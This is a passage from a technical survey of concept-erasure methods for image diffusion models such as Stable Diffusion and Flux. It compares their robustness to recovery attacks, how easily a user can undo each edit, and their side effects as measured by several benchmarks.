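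Kumar and colleagues also compared BLOCK with SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 3.5. SAeUron left styles recognisable in 33.5 percent of images and objects in 35.6 percent, both only about three percentage points higher than with BLOCK.

On Flux, BLOCK reduced nudity detections across the standard prompts from 605 to 153, while FID rose from 21.3 to 22.8. UCE left 173 detections with an FID of 30.7. BLOCK gives partial protection against adversarial prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 58.1 to 25.2 percent and P4D's from 67.3 to 35.6 percent.

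The transcoder takes 101 minutes to train for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 11 minutes for Infinity-2B. After that, erasing a concept takes about a second, and erasing several concepts gives the same result in any order. However, how well it erases a concept depends on the training prompts. When the transcoder trained on only five of ten styles, the classifier missed the erased style in 71.2 percent of images for those five and 52.6 percent for the other five. With the unedited model, the classifier already misses the style in an average of 37.9 percent of images across all ten styles.

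### Do these methods depend on the prompt?

BLOCK changes only what text passes on to the generator, as does *Concept Steerers* (2025), which applies a sparse autoencoder to the text embeddings. With an empty prompt, BLOCK's transcoder gives almost the same output as the layer it replaced, and all other weights are unchanged. An inverted latent or a half-finished picture of the concept should therefore produce much the same image as before erasure. An adapter that feeds a picture's features directly to the attention layers would also bypass the transcoder.

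There is more reason to expect the other methods to resist recovery through images and latents. ConceptPrune's weight removal, the Flux masks, SAeUron's suppression and the retrained block in *Concept Acupuncturist* all act on image features, and they can affect any input that passes through the parts of the model they change. All four could target a feature that responds to Van Gogh's brushstrokes in the latent, whatever the prompt.

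But these methods use prompts to choose which units to change, and two of them do not examine the later steps of generation. By those steps, the latent contains a church whether generation began with the word "church" or a photograph of one. Relying on prompts might matter little if these steps were included, because both inputs might then activate the same units.

ConceptPrune chooses which weights to remove using scores from the first fifth of the denoising steps, when the latent is still mostly noise and two runs differ mainly because of their prompts. Editing an image with SDEdit, at the noise levels Meng and colleagues recommend for sketches, skips the first 40 to 70 percent of the steps, including all the steps ConceptPrune used for scoring. Removing the weights still affects the later steps, but ConceptPrune did not choose them for their effect there.

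*Concept Acupuncturist* goes further in this direction because it trains with single-step generation, so every latent it trains on is pure noise, with no partly formed church. The erasure lasts when generation takes more steps, but those later latents come from the edited model, which has already avoided the concept at the first step. When image editing starts from a photograph, the block receives activations unlike any in its training set.

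The loss for the Flux masks has a different gap because its target is the original model's image for an empty prompt. If some starting noise produces the concept without a prompt, the target contains the concept, and the loss doesn't train the mask to remove it.

Chavhan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and *Concept Acupuncturist* all test robustness with text. Their results therefore support the claim that erasure does not depend on particular wording, which is weaker than the claim that it does not depend on the prompt.

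To choose the units more directly, a developer could add the same noise to a picture of the concept and to its edited counterpart, run both through the model with an empty prompt, and score each unit by how much its activation differs. If this selects mostly the same units as the prompts did, prompt-based selection is good enough. If not, the units found only with the pictures are the most likely to make the concept recoverable through an image.

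### An audit with sparse features

Shi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to choose the directions that their November 2026 audit adds to an erased model's activations. They tested six methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, and the newer SPEED and SDErasure. None of the six removes neurons or sparse features, so the audit says nothing directly about ConceptPrune or its relatives. It works as follows:

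1. The original and erased models generate images from paired prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. The audit keeps the cases in which the original draws the cat and the erased model does not.
2. It ranks 38 places in the U-Net by how much the original model's activations differ between the two prompts, and keeps the top three.
3. It trains a sparse autoencoder at each place, on the original model's activations only.
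4. It selects ten features per place whose response to the concept was strong and consistent before erasure and weak afterwards.
5. While the erased model generates new scenes, the audit adds the original model's average response on those 30 features to the activations, at every step and image position.

The fourth step selects features by a score, which is the feature's consistency multiplied by the fraction of its response that erasure removed. Suppose a feature's value is 2.0 higher for cats than for dogs in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its consistency is $2.0/0.5 = 4$. If the difference in the erased model is 0.4, a fifth of the response remains, and the feature scores $4 \times (1-0.2) = 3.2$.

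The control adds a direction of the same kind, but built from random features. The audit counts a concept as recovered if the chosen features bring it back at least 20 percentage points more often than the random ones and the difference in detector scores is statistically significant.

The 13 concepts and six methods gave 78 combinations, 67 of which had enough usable cases. The concept returned in 40 of those 67 under at least one of two ways of ranking the places. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles and copyrighted content in 14 of 39. With ESD-u, the audit recovered trucks, Seurat's style, stormtroopers and nudity as well as bicycles.

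Under the more successful ranking, the chosen features brought the concept back in 40 percent of images on average, compared with 35 percent for features chosen by SAeUron's scoring. Random features brought it back in 2 percent and features for a different concept in 4 percent, so a general disturbance of the network doesn't explain the effect.

These percentages are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because they had seen some test results before settling the procedure, and the count of 40 takes the better of two attempts for each combination. After settling the procedure, they generated new images for cats erased with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15 percent), compared with 76 percent earlier for the same combination. It found none in the 48 images from the random control, so the difference fell short of their 20-point threshold.

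The detector also accepted some poor images, such as cat fur without a cat, or repeated bicycle frames in place of the person the prompt asked for. Three people judged a sample of the cat images and found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. In a small trial on Flux with English springers, the results barely differed, at 11 of 48 against 8 of 48.

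The added direction could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it, so the direction may itself supply the concept. This makes it harder to tell what remained in the erased models. But the audit does show that their later layers can still turn such a signal into a picture, at least for objects and nudity, so the models have not lost the ability to draw these concepts. Running the audit on ConceptPrune would test whether cutting feed-forward weights removes this ability or only weakens the signal that normally triggers it.

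### Undoing the edit

Kumar and colleagues describe BLOCK as impossible to remove, even for someone who has the weights. They contrast it with add-on modules such as SAeUron, which a user can detach, just as they can detach the small erasers that some other methods attach to a frozen model. The generator would stop working without the transcoder, but a user can replace the transcoder with the original layer, which is in the public release of each model they tested.

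| Method | What it changes | How a user with the weights can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | Zeroes entries in 16 feed-forward matrices | Copy the matrices from the original model |
| Flux masks | Switches off neurons in feed-forward and normalisation layers | Copy those layers from the original model |
| SAeUron | Adds a module and leaves the weights alone | Leave out the module |
| *Concept Acupuncturist* | Retrains one U-Net block | Copy the block from the original model |
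| BLOCK | Replaces the text layers | Put the original layers back |

The differences matter more when a developer releases only the edited model. SAeUron offers no protection against a user who runs the model locally, because the underlying weights are complete. With the other methods, the user would have to retrain the missing part. BLOCK is probably the easiest of these to undo, since the image generator is intact and only a small text layer needs retraining. ConceptPrune and the Flux masks delete values from the released file, although the network might learn to compensate for the loss. Liu and Zhang's fine-tuning test would measure how much training that takes.

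## Erasure in adapters and image encoders

SAeUron suppresses a concept with an added module and does not change the generator's weights. Other methods build the eraser as an adapter, a small trained module attached to a frozen model. "Adapter-based erasure" can also mean removing a person from a generator that takes a face instead of a prompt, or hardening the image encoder that feeds an adapter such as IP-Adapter. These defences protect against different inputs, and users can bypass them in different ways.

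### Erasers that plug into a model

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced SPM, short for semi-permeable membrane. It adds two trained vectors to a layer with frozen weights $W$:

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^\top x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

The number $v_{\text{reg}}^\top x$ measures how much of the concept is in the input $x$, and it scales the correction $v_{\text{sig}}$. Suppose $W$ copies its input, and $x = (1, 2)$, where the first number stands for a tree and the second for Snoopy. If $v_{\text{reg}} = (0, 0.5)$ and $v_{\text{sig}} = (0, -2)$, the measured amount is 1 and the output is $(1, 0)$. An input of $(1, 0)$ passes through unchanged because its measured amount is 0.

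The erasing loss is the same as ESD's, except that it uses a chosen replacement concept instead of the empty prompt. A retention loss keeps predictions for other text embeddings at their original values. It samples concepts far from the erased one more often than concepts close to it, so predictions for synonyms of the erased concept can also change.

An SPM for Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes up 1.7 megabytes and does little damage to other content. After Snoopy was erased, SPM's pictures of Mickey Mouse had an FID of 28.4 from the original model's, compared with 129.1 for ESD's. But SPM's erasure was weaker. CLIP classified 20 percent of SPM's images as the replacement concept rather than Snoopy, compared with 78 percent of ESD's.

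During generation, SPM multiplies the correction by a number $\gamma$ that depends on the prompt. $\gamma$ is the larger of two scores: the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. For a long description of a night sky in the style of Van Gogh, the similarity is 0.46, but the prompt contains his full name, so $\gamma = 1$.

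This gate protects unrelated prompts but weakens the eraser when the prompt doesn't name the concept. With an empty prompt, no tokens match, so the gate depends only on the CLIP similarity, even if the latent clearly shows Snoopy. If $\gamma$ were 0.46 in the example above, the output would be $(1, 1.08)$, and more than half of Snoopy would remain. This fits Wang and colleagues' editing tests, where SPM barely lowered the CLIP scores of erased characters.

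Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, put the eraser after each cross-attention layer, where it works on image features that have already taken in the prompt. The erasers add 0.37 percent to the U-Net's weights and also train with ESD's loss. A mask $M$, made from the cross-attention maps, marks where the concept appears. A second loss penalises the eraser's output $o$ everywhere else:

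$$\|o\odot(1-M)\|^2$$

Training alternates between the eraser and the adversarial prompts. In an ablation with paraphrased prompts, a detector found the erased object in 39.4 percent of images after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, 34.9 percent with the eraser alone, and 17.6 percent with the mask and adversarial training added. Recognition of other objects rose from 75.2 to 82.1 percent. Against the eraser, 1.1 percent of Ring-A-Bell attacks aimed at recovering nudity succeeded, compared with 59.2 percent of those aimed at violence.

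Receler's position in the model gives it direct access to visual features, but its training always uses the concept's name. That may explain why M-ErasureBench so easily recovered concepts that Receler had erased, using inverted latents and an empty prompt.

### Moving an eraser to a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a direction that corresponds to Snoopy in the base model should still correspond to Snoopy afterwards. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without further training, to version 1.5 and three popular community models. In their example images, the concepts stayed erased.

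Transfer also saves training time. SPM takes 1.2 hours to train per concept and ESD takes 0.7, but ESD has to be retrained for every model. Erasing 20 concepts from five models therefore takes 24 hours with SPM and 70 with ESD. However, each SPM adds 0.15 seconds to an image that normally takes three seconds to generate, so 20 of them double the generation time.

Flux needs a different design because it has no separate cross-attention layers. Fan and colleagues found that its attention maps still correlate with the text embeddings, although simply editing those maps gives fragile erasure. Schechter, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*, add an extra token to the attention layers and leave Flux's weights frozen:

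1. They run Flux on a picture of the concept and save the key and value of the concept's word at every layer.
2. The eraser token starts with a scaled copy of that key and with the same value.
3. Training adjusts only the eraser's keys and their scale. One loss reduces attention to the concept's word, another preserves attention to other words, and a third keeps the picture unchanged.
4. For generation, they replace the eraser's value with that of a neutral word, such as "person" for Buzz Lightyear or "hammer" for a chainsaw.

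During training, the eraser token uses the concept's value, so attention can shift to it without changing the image. Replacing that value after training makes the model draw something else in the parts of the image that attend to the token.

The scaled key concentrates this effect at image positions with high attention scores for the concept's word. If a position has a score of 3 for the word and the scale is 2, its score for the new key is 6. Softmax then gives the eraser token $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as the word. A position with a score of 0 gives the two tokens equal attention.

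The supplement to *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* tests the same keys and values on versions of Flux fine-tuned on celebrities, cartoon characters and objects such as garbage trucks. For ten concepts, the erasure score was 0.194, compared with 0.20 for the original Flux on the same categories. The score appears to be the share of images that still show the concept. If so, the eraser works about as well on the fine-tuned versions as on the original, but fails in about a fifth of images on both.

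The test shows only that the eraser works when someone attaches it to a fine-tuned model, although the supplement describes this as robustness to fine-tuning. Whoever does the fine-tuning could leave the eraser off. The test also does little to distinguish this method from the baselines, because concepts that the baselines erased from Flux did not reliably return after fine-tuning either. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that most erasure research pays little attention to later fine-tuning.

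The supplement's inpainting examples are closer to recovery through an image. The eraser works better when the mask hides more of the concept, which suggests that the visible part helps the model complete the concept.

Developers can also transfer an edited text encoder to other models that use the same encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits CLIP's text encoder for Stable Diffusion, then puts it into Flux and a fine-tuned U-Net model without further training. Flux has a second text encoder, T5, which the edit leaves unchanged. Neither encoder processes a starting latent.

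### Merging an eraser into the weights

A user who runs the model locally can simply leave a separate eraser out. Because SPM's correction is linear, a developer can prevent this by merging it into the layer:

$$W' = W + v_{\text{sig}}v_{\text{reg}}^\top$$

The merged layer gives the same output as the original layer with an SPM at full strength, with no module to detach. A user can still undo the edit by copying back the original weights or, if the SPM is public, by subtracting it. Receler's erasers could be merged this way only if they contained no nonlinear steps.

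Merging removes the prompt gate, because $\gamma$ changes with every prompt and $W'$ is fixed. The merged eraser affects unrelated content more, but it should also be stronger when the prompt is empty. Merged SPMs may therefore resist inverted latents better than separate ones, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, trains SPMs on several concepts and merges them to moderate its generator. According to the code repository, loading an SPM as an ordinary LoRA disables the gate and affects other concepts more. Users of a hosted service can't remove the eraser even if the developer doesn't merge it, so merging matters mainly for models that people download.

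Receler combines erasers by averaging their outputs, which weakens each one. Averaging LoRAs in Z-Erase has the same effect. SPM adds its corrections together, so each one keeps its full strength, but their side effects accumulate.

### Removing a person from a face generator

Arc2Face is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that generates new pictures of a person from a photograph. A face-recognition network called ArcFace turns the photograph into an embedding of 512 numbers, which replaces one word in a fixed prompt. The prompt contains no name to erase, so the defence has to change how the model responds to a region of face embeddings.

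Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, do this by training the model to draw someone else. PIU stands for Proximity-guided Identity Unlearning. Let $c_f$ be the encoded face to forget and $c_a$ the replacement. The training target is

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_f)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a)]$$

This is the same target as ESD's, except that it uses the replacement face where ESD uses an empty prompt. Arc2Face still draws a generic face when it has no face condition, and when the researchers used that as the target, the pictures became unstable and less realistic. A retention loss, with a weight of 10, keeps predictions for other people at their original values.

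With $\eta = 0$, the model learns to treat one person as the other, but the original person often stays recognisable. In a test on ten people, similarity to the erased person was 0.564 with $\eta = 0$, 0.341 with $\eta = 1$ and 0.185 with $\eta = 3$. The strongest setting also lowered a face-quality score from 0.745 to 0.672, so the main experiments use $\eta = 1$.

To choose the replacement, PIU averages each person's ArcFace embeddings in the dataset and randomly picks someone whose cosine similarity to the erased person is between 0.19 and 0.21. The researchers argue that a more similar face gives too weak a training signal, while a very different one could distort the model.

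Their ablation only partly supports 0.2 as the best choice. A more distant replacement, at 0.1, gave lower similarity to the erased person than 0.2 did (0.289 instead of 0.392) and almost the same similarity for other people (0.712 instead of 0.713). The argument for 0.2 is that it shifted the overall distribution of other people's pictures less.

PIU trains only the cross-attention layers that best distinguish one person from another, which contain 4.29 percent of the weights. Training the whole network badly degraded generated faces of other people. Each training step uses a random mixture of the erased person's embeddings, much as TICoE mixes prompts, so that the erasure covers more than the available photographs.

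The main test erased 50 celebrities, each from a separate model. The baselines were UCE, SISS (which removes the influence of chosen training images) and WID (an earlier method for erasing identities). The researchers had to adapt all three to Arc2Face. The table gives the average ArcFace similarity between generated faces and the intended person, along with a combined score called SRK.

| Method | Erased person | Other people | SRK |
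|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 |

PIU and WID suppress the erased person about equally well, but PIU preserves other people much better. A second face-recognition network, AdaFace, gave almost the same results.

SRK exaggerates PIU's advantage. Let $A_R$ be the share of other people's pictures that ArcFace matches to the right person, and $A_U$ the share of the erased person's pictures that it still matches to that person. The score is

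$$\mathrm{SRK} = \frac{A_R}{A_U+0.01}$$

With perfect retention, the SRK score is 100 when no pictures match the erased person and 50 when 1 percent do. A large gap in SRK can therefore come from a very small difference in forgetting.

PIU's protection may not extend to latents made from photographs. Its training latents are Gaussian noise at every timestep, even at late steps, when the latents in real generation would already show a face. Neither loss trains the prediction the model makes without a face condition. If someone added some noise to a photograph of the erased person and denoised it without a face condition, the model could well reproduce that person, but the researchers did not test this.

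### Is the nearest replacement a poor choice?

In August 2026, Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, compared replacements for the same generator, using an adapter that changes the face embedding $x$ before Arc2Face receives it:

$$A(x) = \mathrm{normalise}(x+UDx)$$

The matrix $D$ reduces the 512 numbers to eight, and $U$ expands them back to 512, which makes this a rank-8 adapter with 8,192 trained weights. One loss moves the erased person's embeddings towards the replacement, and other losses keep everyone else's embeddings close to their original values.

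Tok describes this as redirecting the input, not erasing anything from the generator's weights. If a user bypasses the adapter, Arc2Face generates images of the person as before.

The test used 30 people from the CelebA dataset, chosen because their closest neighbours in ArcFace's embedding space were unusually close. For each person, Tok tried four ways of choosing a replacement from the three nearest neighbours. An image counted as a match for a person if its similarity to them was at least 0.1465 and no one else in a group of seven was closer. A group counted as clean if none of its images matched the erased person.

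| Replacement | Average similarity | Clean groups | Images matching erased person (%) | Replacement's own images matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.87 | 9 of 30 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| Random | 0.55 | 20 of 30 | 25.8 | 77.1 |
| Middle | 0.34 | 28 of 30 | 2.6 | 92.2 |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 30 of 30 | 0.0 | 94.3 |

The average match rate for the six other people in each group stayed near 89 percent. Tok concludes that the nearest replacement is too close, so the redirected face often still matches the original person.

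The dataset may explain much of this result, because some of the nearest "neighbours" may be the same person under a second label. A similarity of 0.87 is extremely high for two different people. On a related dataset, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that photographs with a similarity above 0.6 almost always showed the same person. Tok compares averages of several photographs, which tend to score higher than single photographs, but even so the middle neighbour scored only 0.34.

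The match rates fit this explanation. When Tok redirected faces to the nearest neighbour, 48 percent of the images matched that neighbour and 52 percent matched the erased person, which is close to the even split we would expect if both labels referred to the same face.

The nearest neighbour's own match rate also seems to be low whichever replacement the adapter uses. With the least similar replacement, the three neighbours' own images matched 79.9 percent of the time on average. The least similar neighbour's rate was 94.3 percent, so the other two averaged 72.7 percent. If the middle neighbour's rate was about 92 percent, as it was when it served as the replacement, the nearest neighbour's was about 53 percent. That is almost the same as when the nearest neighbour was the replacement, so redirection probably isn't causing the low rate. Looking at photographs of the closest pairs would help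 settle whether it is.

The comparison between the middle and least similar neighbours doesn't depend on these pairs and supports Tok's conclusion, but the difference is only 2.6 percentage points. PIU's ablation also supports the conclusion. Tok cites PIU as a method that favours nearby replacements, but PIU's chosen similarity of 0.2 is lower than any of the average similarities in Tok's test.

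Even the least similar replacement may be too close to the erased person. Its images had a median similarity of 0.23 to that person, above the matching threshold of 0.1465. They did not count as matches because they were even more similar to the replacement. A system that compared them only with the erased person would match at least half of them. PIU's average of 0.31 would also exceed this threshold if the two papers' scores are comparable.

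Tok warns that redirecting one real person's face to another could expose the second person to misuse, and recommends using synthetic faces or those of consenting people instead. PIU's replacements are also real people.

Tok tried to reproduce PIU with its published settings before the official code was available, but could not get a model that both forgot the erased person and preserved others. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues have since released the code.

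### Hardening the encoder behind IP-Adapter

*Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) compares defences against an attack on generators that use IP-Adapter. The attacker imperceptibly alters a harmless picture so that the image encoder treats it as explicit, and anyone who then uses the picture as an image prompt may get an explicit result.

A filter can reject altered pictures before generation by measuring how close their CLIP features are to those of the word "nudity". With Stable Diffusion 1.5, harmless pictures had an average similarity of 0.169 and altered ones about 0.296, with little overlap. But harmless pictures averaged 0.340 with one of the SDXL adapters, so each encoder needs its own cut-off.

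The scores of harmless and altered pictures can also overlap. For one kind of alteration with Kolors, another image generator, harmless pictures averaged 0.145 with a standard deviation of 0.020, and altered ones averaged 0.191 with a standard deviation of 0.027. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off halfway between the averages would reject about an eighth of harmless pictures and accept about a fifth of altered ones. Filters on the output make mistakes too, and either kind of filter can refuse a user who chose the picture innocently.

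Chen and colleagues also tested ESD-u with image prompts, which few studies of erasure have done. ESD-u reduced nudity, and the model still largely followed harmless image prompts. But nudity increased as they raised $\lambda$, the weight on IP-Adapter's attention output, so they concluded that ESD-u had not erased the concept globally. Negative prompts also became less effective as $\lambda$ rose. SLD, which steers guidance away from unsafe content, reduced nudity further at its strongest settings, but the model then often ignored harmless image prompts too.

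They then replaced IP-Adapter's CLIP image encoder with one fine-tuned by an existing adversarial method, FARE. If $f^*$ is the original encoder and $f$ the new one, FARE minimises the worst error over small changes $\delta$ to a picture $x$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\|f(x+\delta)-f^*(x)\|^2$$

The new encoder therefore learns to give an altered picture nearly the same features that the original encoder gives the unaltered one. The tests allowed pixel changes of up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training.

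FARE balanced safety and fidelity better than SLD and about as well as ESD-u and negative prompts. Its results changed less as the adapter's weight increased. It was also the only one of these defences that helped the generator follow an altered picture's visible content, such as a landscape, rather than only suppressing the explicit result.

Fine-tuning the encoder also shifts the features of unaltered pictures, so generated images follow ordinary image prompts somewhat less faithfully. Chen and colleagues suggest retraining IP-Adapter to work with the new encoder, which might restore some of that fidelity. They also warn that adversarial training may fail against kinds of alteration it did not cover.

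FARE protects against disguised pictures but does not erase a concept. For an openly explicit picture, its target is the original encoder's features, so the adapter should still pass on the nudity. It should also still pass on Taylor Swift's likeness from an ordinary photograph.

### When a user swaps the adapter or encoder

Where a defence sits determines how much of it survives a change of parts:

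| Defence | If the user attaches a new image-prompt adapter | How the user can remove the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SPM or Receler eraser | The eraser still runs, but it did not train with image prompts | Leave out the eraser |
| Merged SPM | The edit stays, but it did not train with image prompts | Restore the original weights or subtract the SPM |
| Edited text encoder | It has no effect on the image prompt | Put back the original encoder |
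| PIU | The edit stays, but it trained only on Arc2Face's own face input | Restore the original cross-attention layers |
| Tok's face adapter | The new input bypasses it | Leave out the adapter |
| FARE encoder | It helps only if the new adapter uses it | Put back the original encoder |

An eraser inside the U-Net has the best chance of working with an unfamiliar adapter. It could respond to features from the picture if it acts after IP-Adapter's output is combined with the text attention's output, but not if it changes only the text keys and values. Receler's erasers sit after each cross-attention layer, so attaching IP-Adapter to a Receler model would be a useful test.

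None of the work discussed here erases a concept inside IP-Adapter or ControlNet. One could train IP-Adapter to produce the same four tokens for a picture of the concept as for a copy edited to remove it. This could protect an online service, but a user running the generator locally could still use the public version of IP-Adapter.

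## Damage to images of other things

Most of the defences described so far report their side effects as FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions from the COCO dataset. Both scores can detect a generator that has broken down, but they can miss a generator that has lost only the ability to draw a few things resembling the erased concept.

### What an average over everyday captions can show

CLIP score is an average, so the fall it shows equals the share of prompts that fail times the fall on those prompts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the original model scored 0.313 on everyday captions, while pictures that no longer showed the requested character scored about 0.175. Suppose an edited model fails completely on 1 percent of captions, or 300 of the usual 30,000. The average then falls by

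$$0.01 \times (0.313 - 0.175) = 0.0014$$

A paper that multiplies the score by 100 and rounds to one decimal place would report a change from 31.3 to 31.2. Readers also can't tell from a drop in the score how the damage is distributed, since ACE's fall from 0.313 to 0.308 after erasing nudity could come from total failure on 3.6 percent of captions or a slight loss on all of them.

FID compares two sets of images through features from an image classifier. With $\mu$ for the average features of a set and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, it is

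$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

If 1 percent of images go wrong, the average moves by only a hundredth of the distance between the failed images and the ones they replace. Even if the square of that distance were 300, the first term of the score comparing the edited model's images with the original's would be $0.01^2 \times 300 = 0.03$. The second term usually changes little too. The reference set is normally real photographs, and the score against those can even improve.

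FID also depends on the number of images. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, the unedited model scored 115.3 on 480 captions and 21.3 on 10,000. Erasing nudity appeared to improve the score on the small set, to 109.0, but worsened it slightly on the large one, to 21.7. The paper notes that FID on general captions varies little with the erased concept, which is why some earlier work left it out for objects and styles. FID on such captions is therefore unlikely to detect damage to concepts closely related to the erased one.

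Testing related concepts helps, but the choice of score still matters. *SPEED* (2025) reports that erasing Snoopy with Ablating Concepts changed the CLIP scores for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and Hello Kitty by at most 0.35 on a 100-point scale. The FIDs for these characters, which seem to measure distance from the original model's pictures, ranged from 26 to 39. The characters were probably still recognisable but looked different.

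### Benchmarks that look near the erased concept

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The ICCV 2025 version covers ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten characters or other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept, and further tests bring the total per concept to 16,000.

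Their pinpoint-ness test measures side effects using the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the erased concept. The edited model generates ten images for each word, and a detector checks whether each image shows what the word names. The table gives percentages averaged over the four categories, along with FID on everyday captions.

| Method | Erased concept still present | Related words drawn correctly | FID |
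|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9 | 59.2 | 13.2 |
| Ablating Concepts | 30.1 | 52.8 | 14.2 |
| UCE | 25.0 | 53.5 | 13.8 |
| SLD | 22.8 | 50.2 | 16.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| MACE | 14.8 | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 26.0 | 14.5 |
| Receler | 8.6 | 31.6 | 15.2 |

The four methods that erased the most also lost nearly half or more of the related words. FID clearly shows this damage only for Selective Amnesia, which adapts a technique from continual learning. ESD and Ablating Concepts have almost the same FID, yet ESD draws half as many related words. For celebrities, MACE's FID was slightly better than the original model's (12.98 against 13.20), but its pinpoint-ness fell from 48.2 to 24.1 percent.

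The absolute figures are rough because the vision-language model that Moon and colleagues used as a detector was correct about 83 percent of the time on characters and styles. For unsafe content, some of the closest words may also describe things that should be erased.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, choose the related concepts by hand and with a language model. Their benchmark, EraseBench, covers more than 100 concepts, related in four ways: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), painters with similar styles, members of the same group (goldfish and koi), and words that go together (sun and moon). Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt. The next table shows how often, in percent, CLIP recognised the related concept. The last column shows how often it still recognised the erased concept in the tests on similar objects.

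| Method | Similar objects | Similar painters | Paired words | Erased object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 | 15.6 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 | 24.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 | 8.7 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 | 8.1 |

UCE does the least damage to images of other things, but it is also the weakest at erasing the target concept. The methods damage other painters' styles more than other objects, and AdvUnlearn and Receler, the two that use adversarial training, damage those styles most. When Receler erased one concept from a group of similar ones, such as goldfish and koi, recognition of the related concepts fell from 92.1 to 36.7 percent.

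A tiger in a generated image can be recognisable and still have misshapen legs, so Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score visible distortions. Higher scores mean cleaner images. Erasing "cat" lowered the score for related animals from 87.7 to between 72 and 75 with all three methods they scored. Eleven people also compared pairs of images and preferred the original model's images to UCE's, even though UCE had preserved the related concepts best.

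*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a third benchmark, with more alarming results. Its 5,056 prompts combine 79 COCO objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". Across six methods, accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent, with the largest drops for concepts close to the erased one. Attributes also moved to the wrong object. With "couch" erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

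These losses are hard to reconcile with the usual scores. If ESD failed on an extra 38 percent of everyday captions, its CLIP score should fall by about 0.05, according to the calculation above, but Wang and colleagues measured a fall of only 0.009 after ESD erased nudity. The erased concepts differ, and wooden cars may be easier to damage than the scenes in ordinary captions. The fall to 53 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would lose.

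### Training pictures contain more than the concept

A nude picture also shows a person, and a Van Gogh painting may show stars. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether erasing a concept also removes things that appear with it, in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*. They chose one word for each erased concept: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh and "freshwater" for the tench. The edited model generates pictures from prompts containing the word, and CLIP compares each picture with that word and 80 COCO object names. The CARE score is the share of pictures for which the chosen word is the best match.

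They compared eleven earlier methods with their own, ReCARE. Here are five of them, with the usual scores alongside:

| Method | "Person", nudity erased | CLIP | FID | "Stars", Van Gogh erased | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.314 | 14.1 | 0.89 | 0.314 | 14.1 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.305 | 13.8 | 0.77 | 0.307 | 14.5 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.293 | 12.7 | 0.05 | 0.286 | 12.6 |
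| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.293 | 15.5 | 0.76 | 0.311 | 14.0 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.291 | 17.8 | 0.31 | 0.305 | 18.2 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.305 | 13.9 | 0.90 | 0.310 | 16.2 |

After erasing nudity, MACE and AdvUnlearn have the same CLIP score, but MACE still generates people and AdvUnlearn mostly doesn't. When MACE erases Van Gogh, the model almost completely stops generating stars, yet its FID is the best in the table.

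The CARE score agreed well with human counts (a correlation of 0.905), but it depends on the model that does the matching. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, the reported ranking of methods changed, although they concluded that it stayed the same. STEREO scored below ESD with CLIP (0.11 against 0.89) but above it with SigLIP (0.28 against 0.23). AdvUnlearn, which they describe as the weakest under both, has the highest SigLIP score, 0.80, though that figure may be a misprint.

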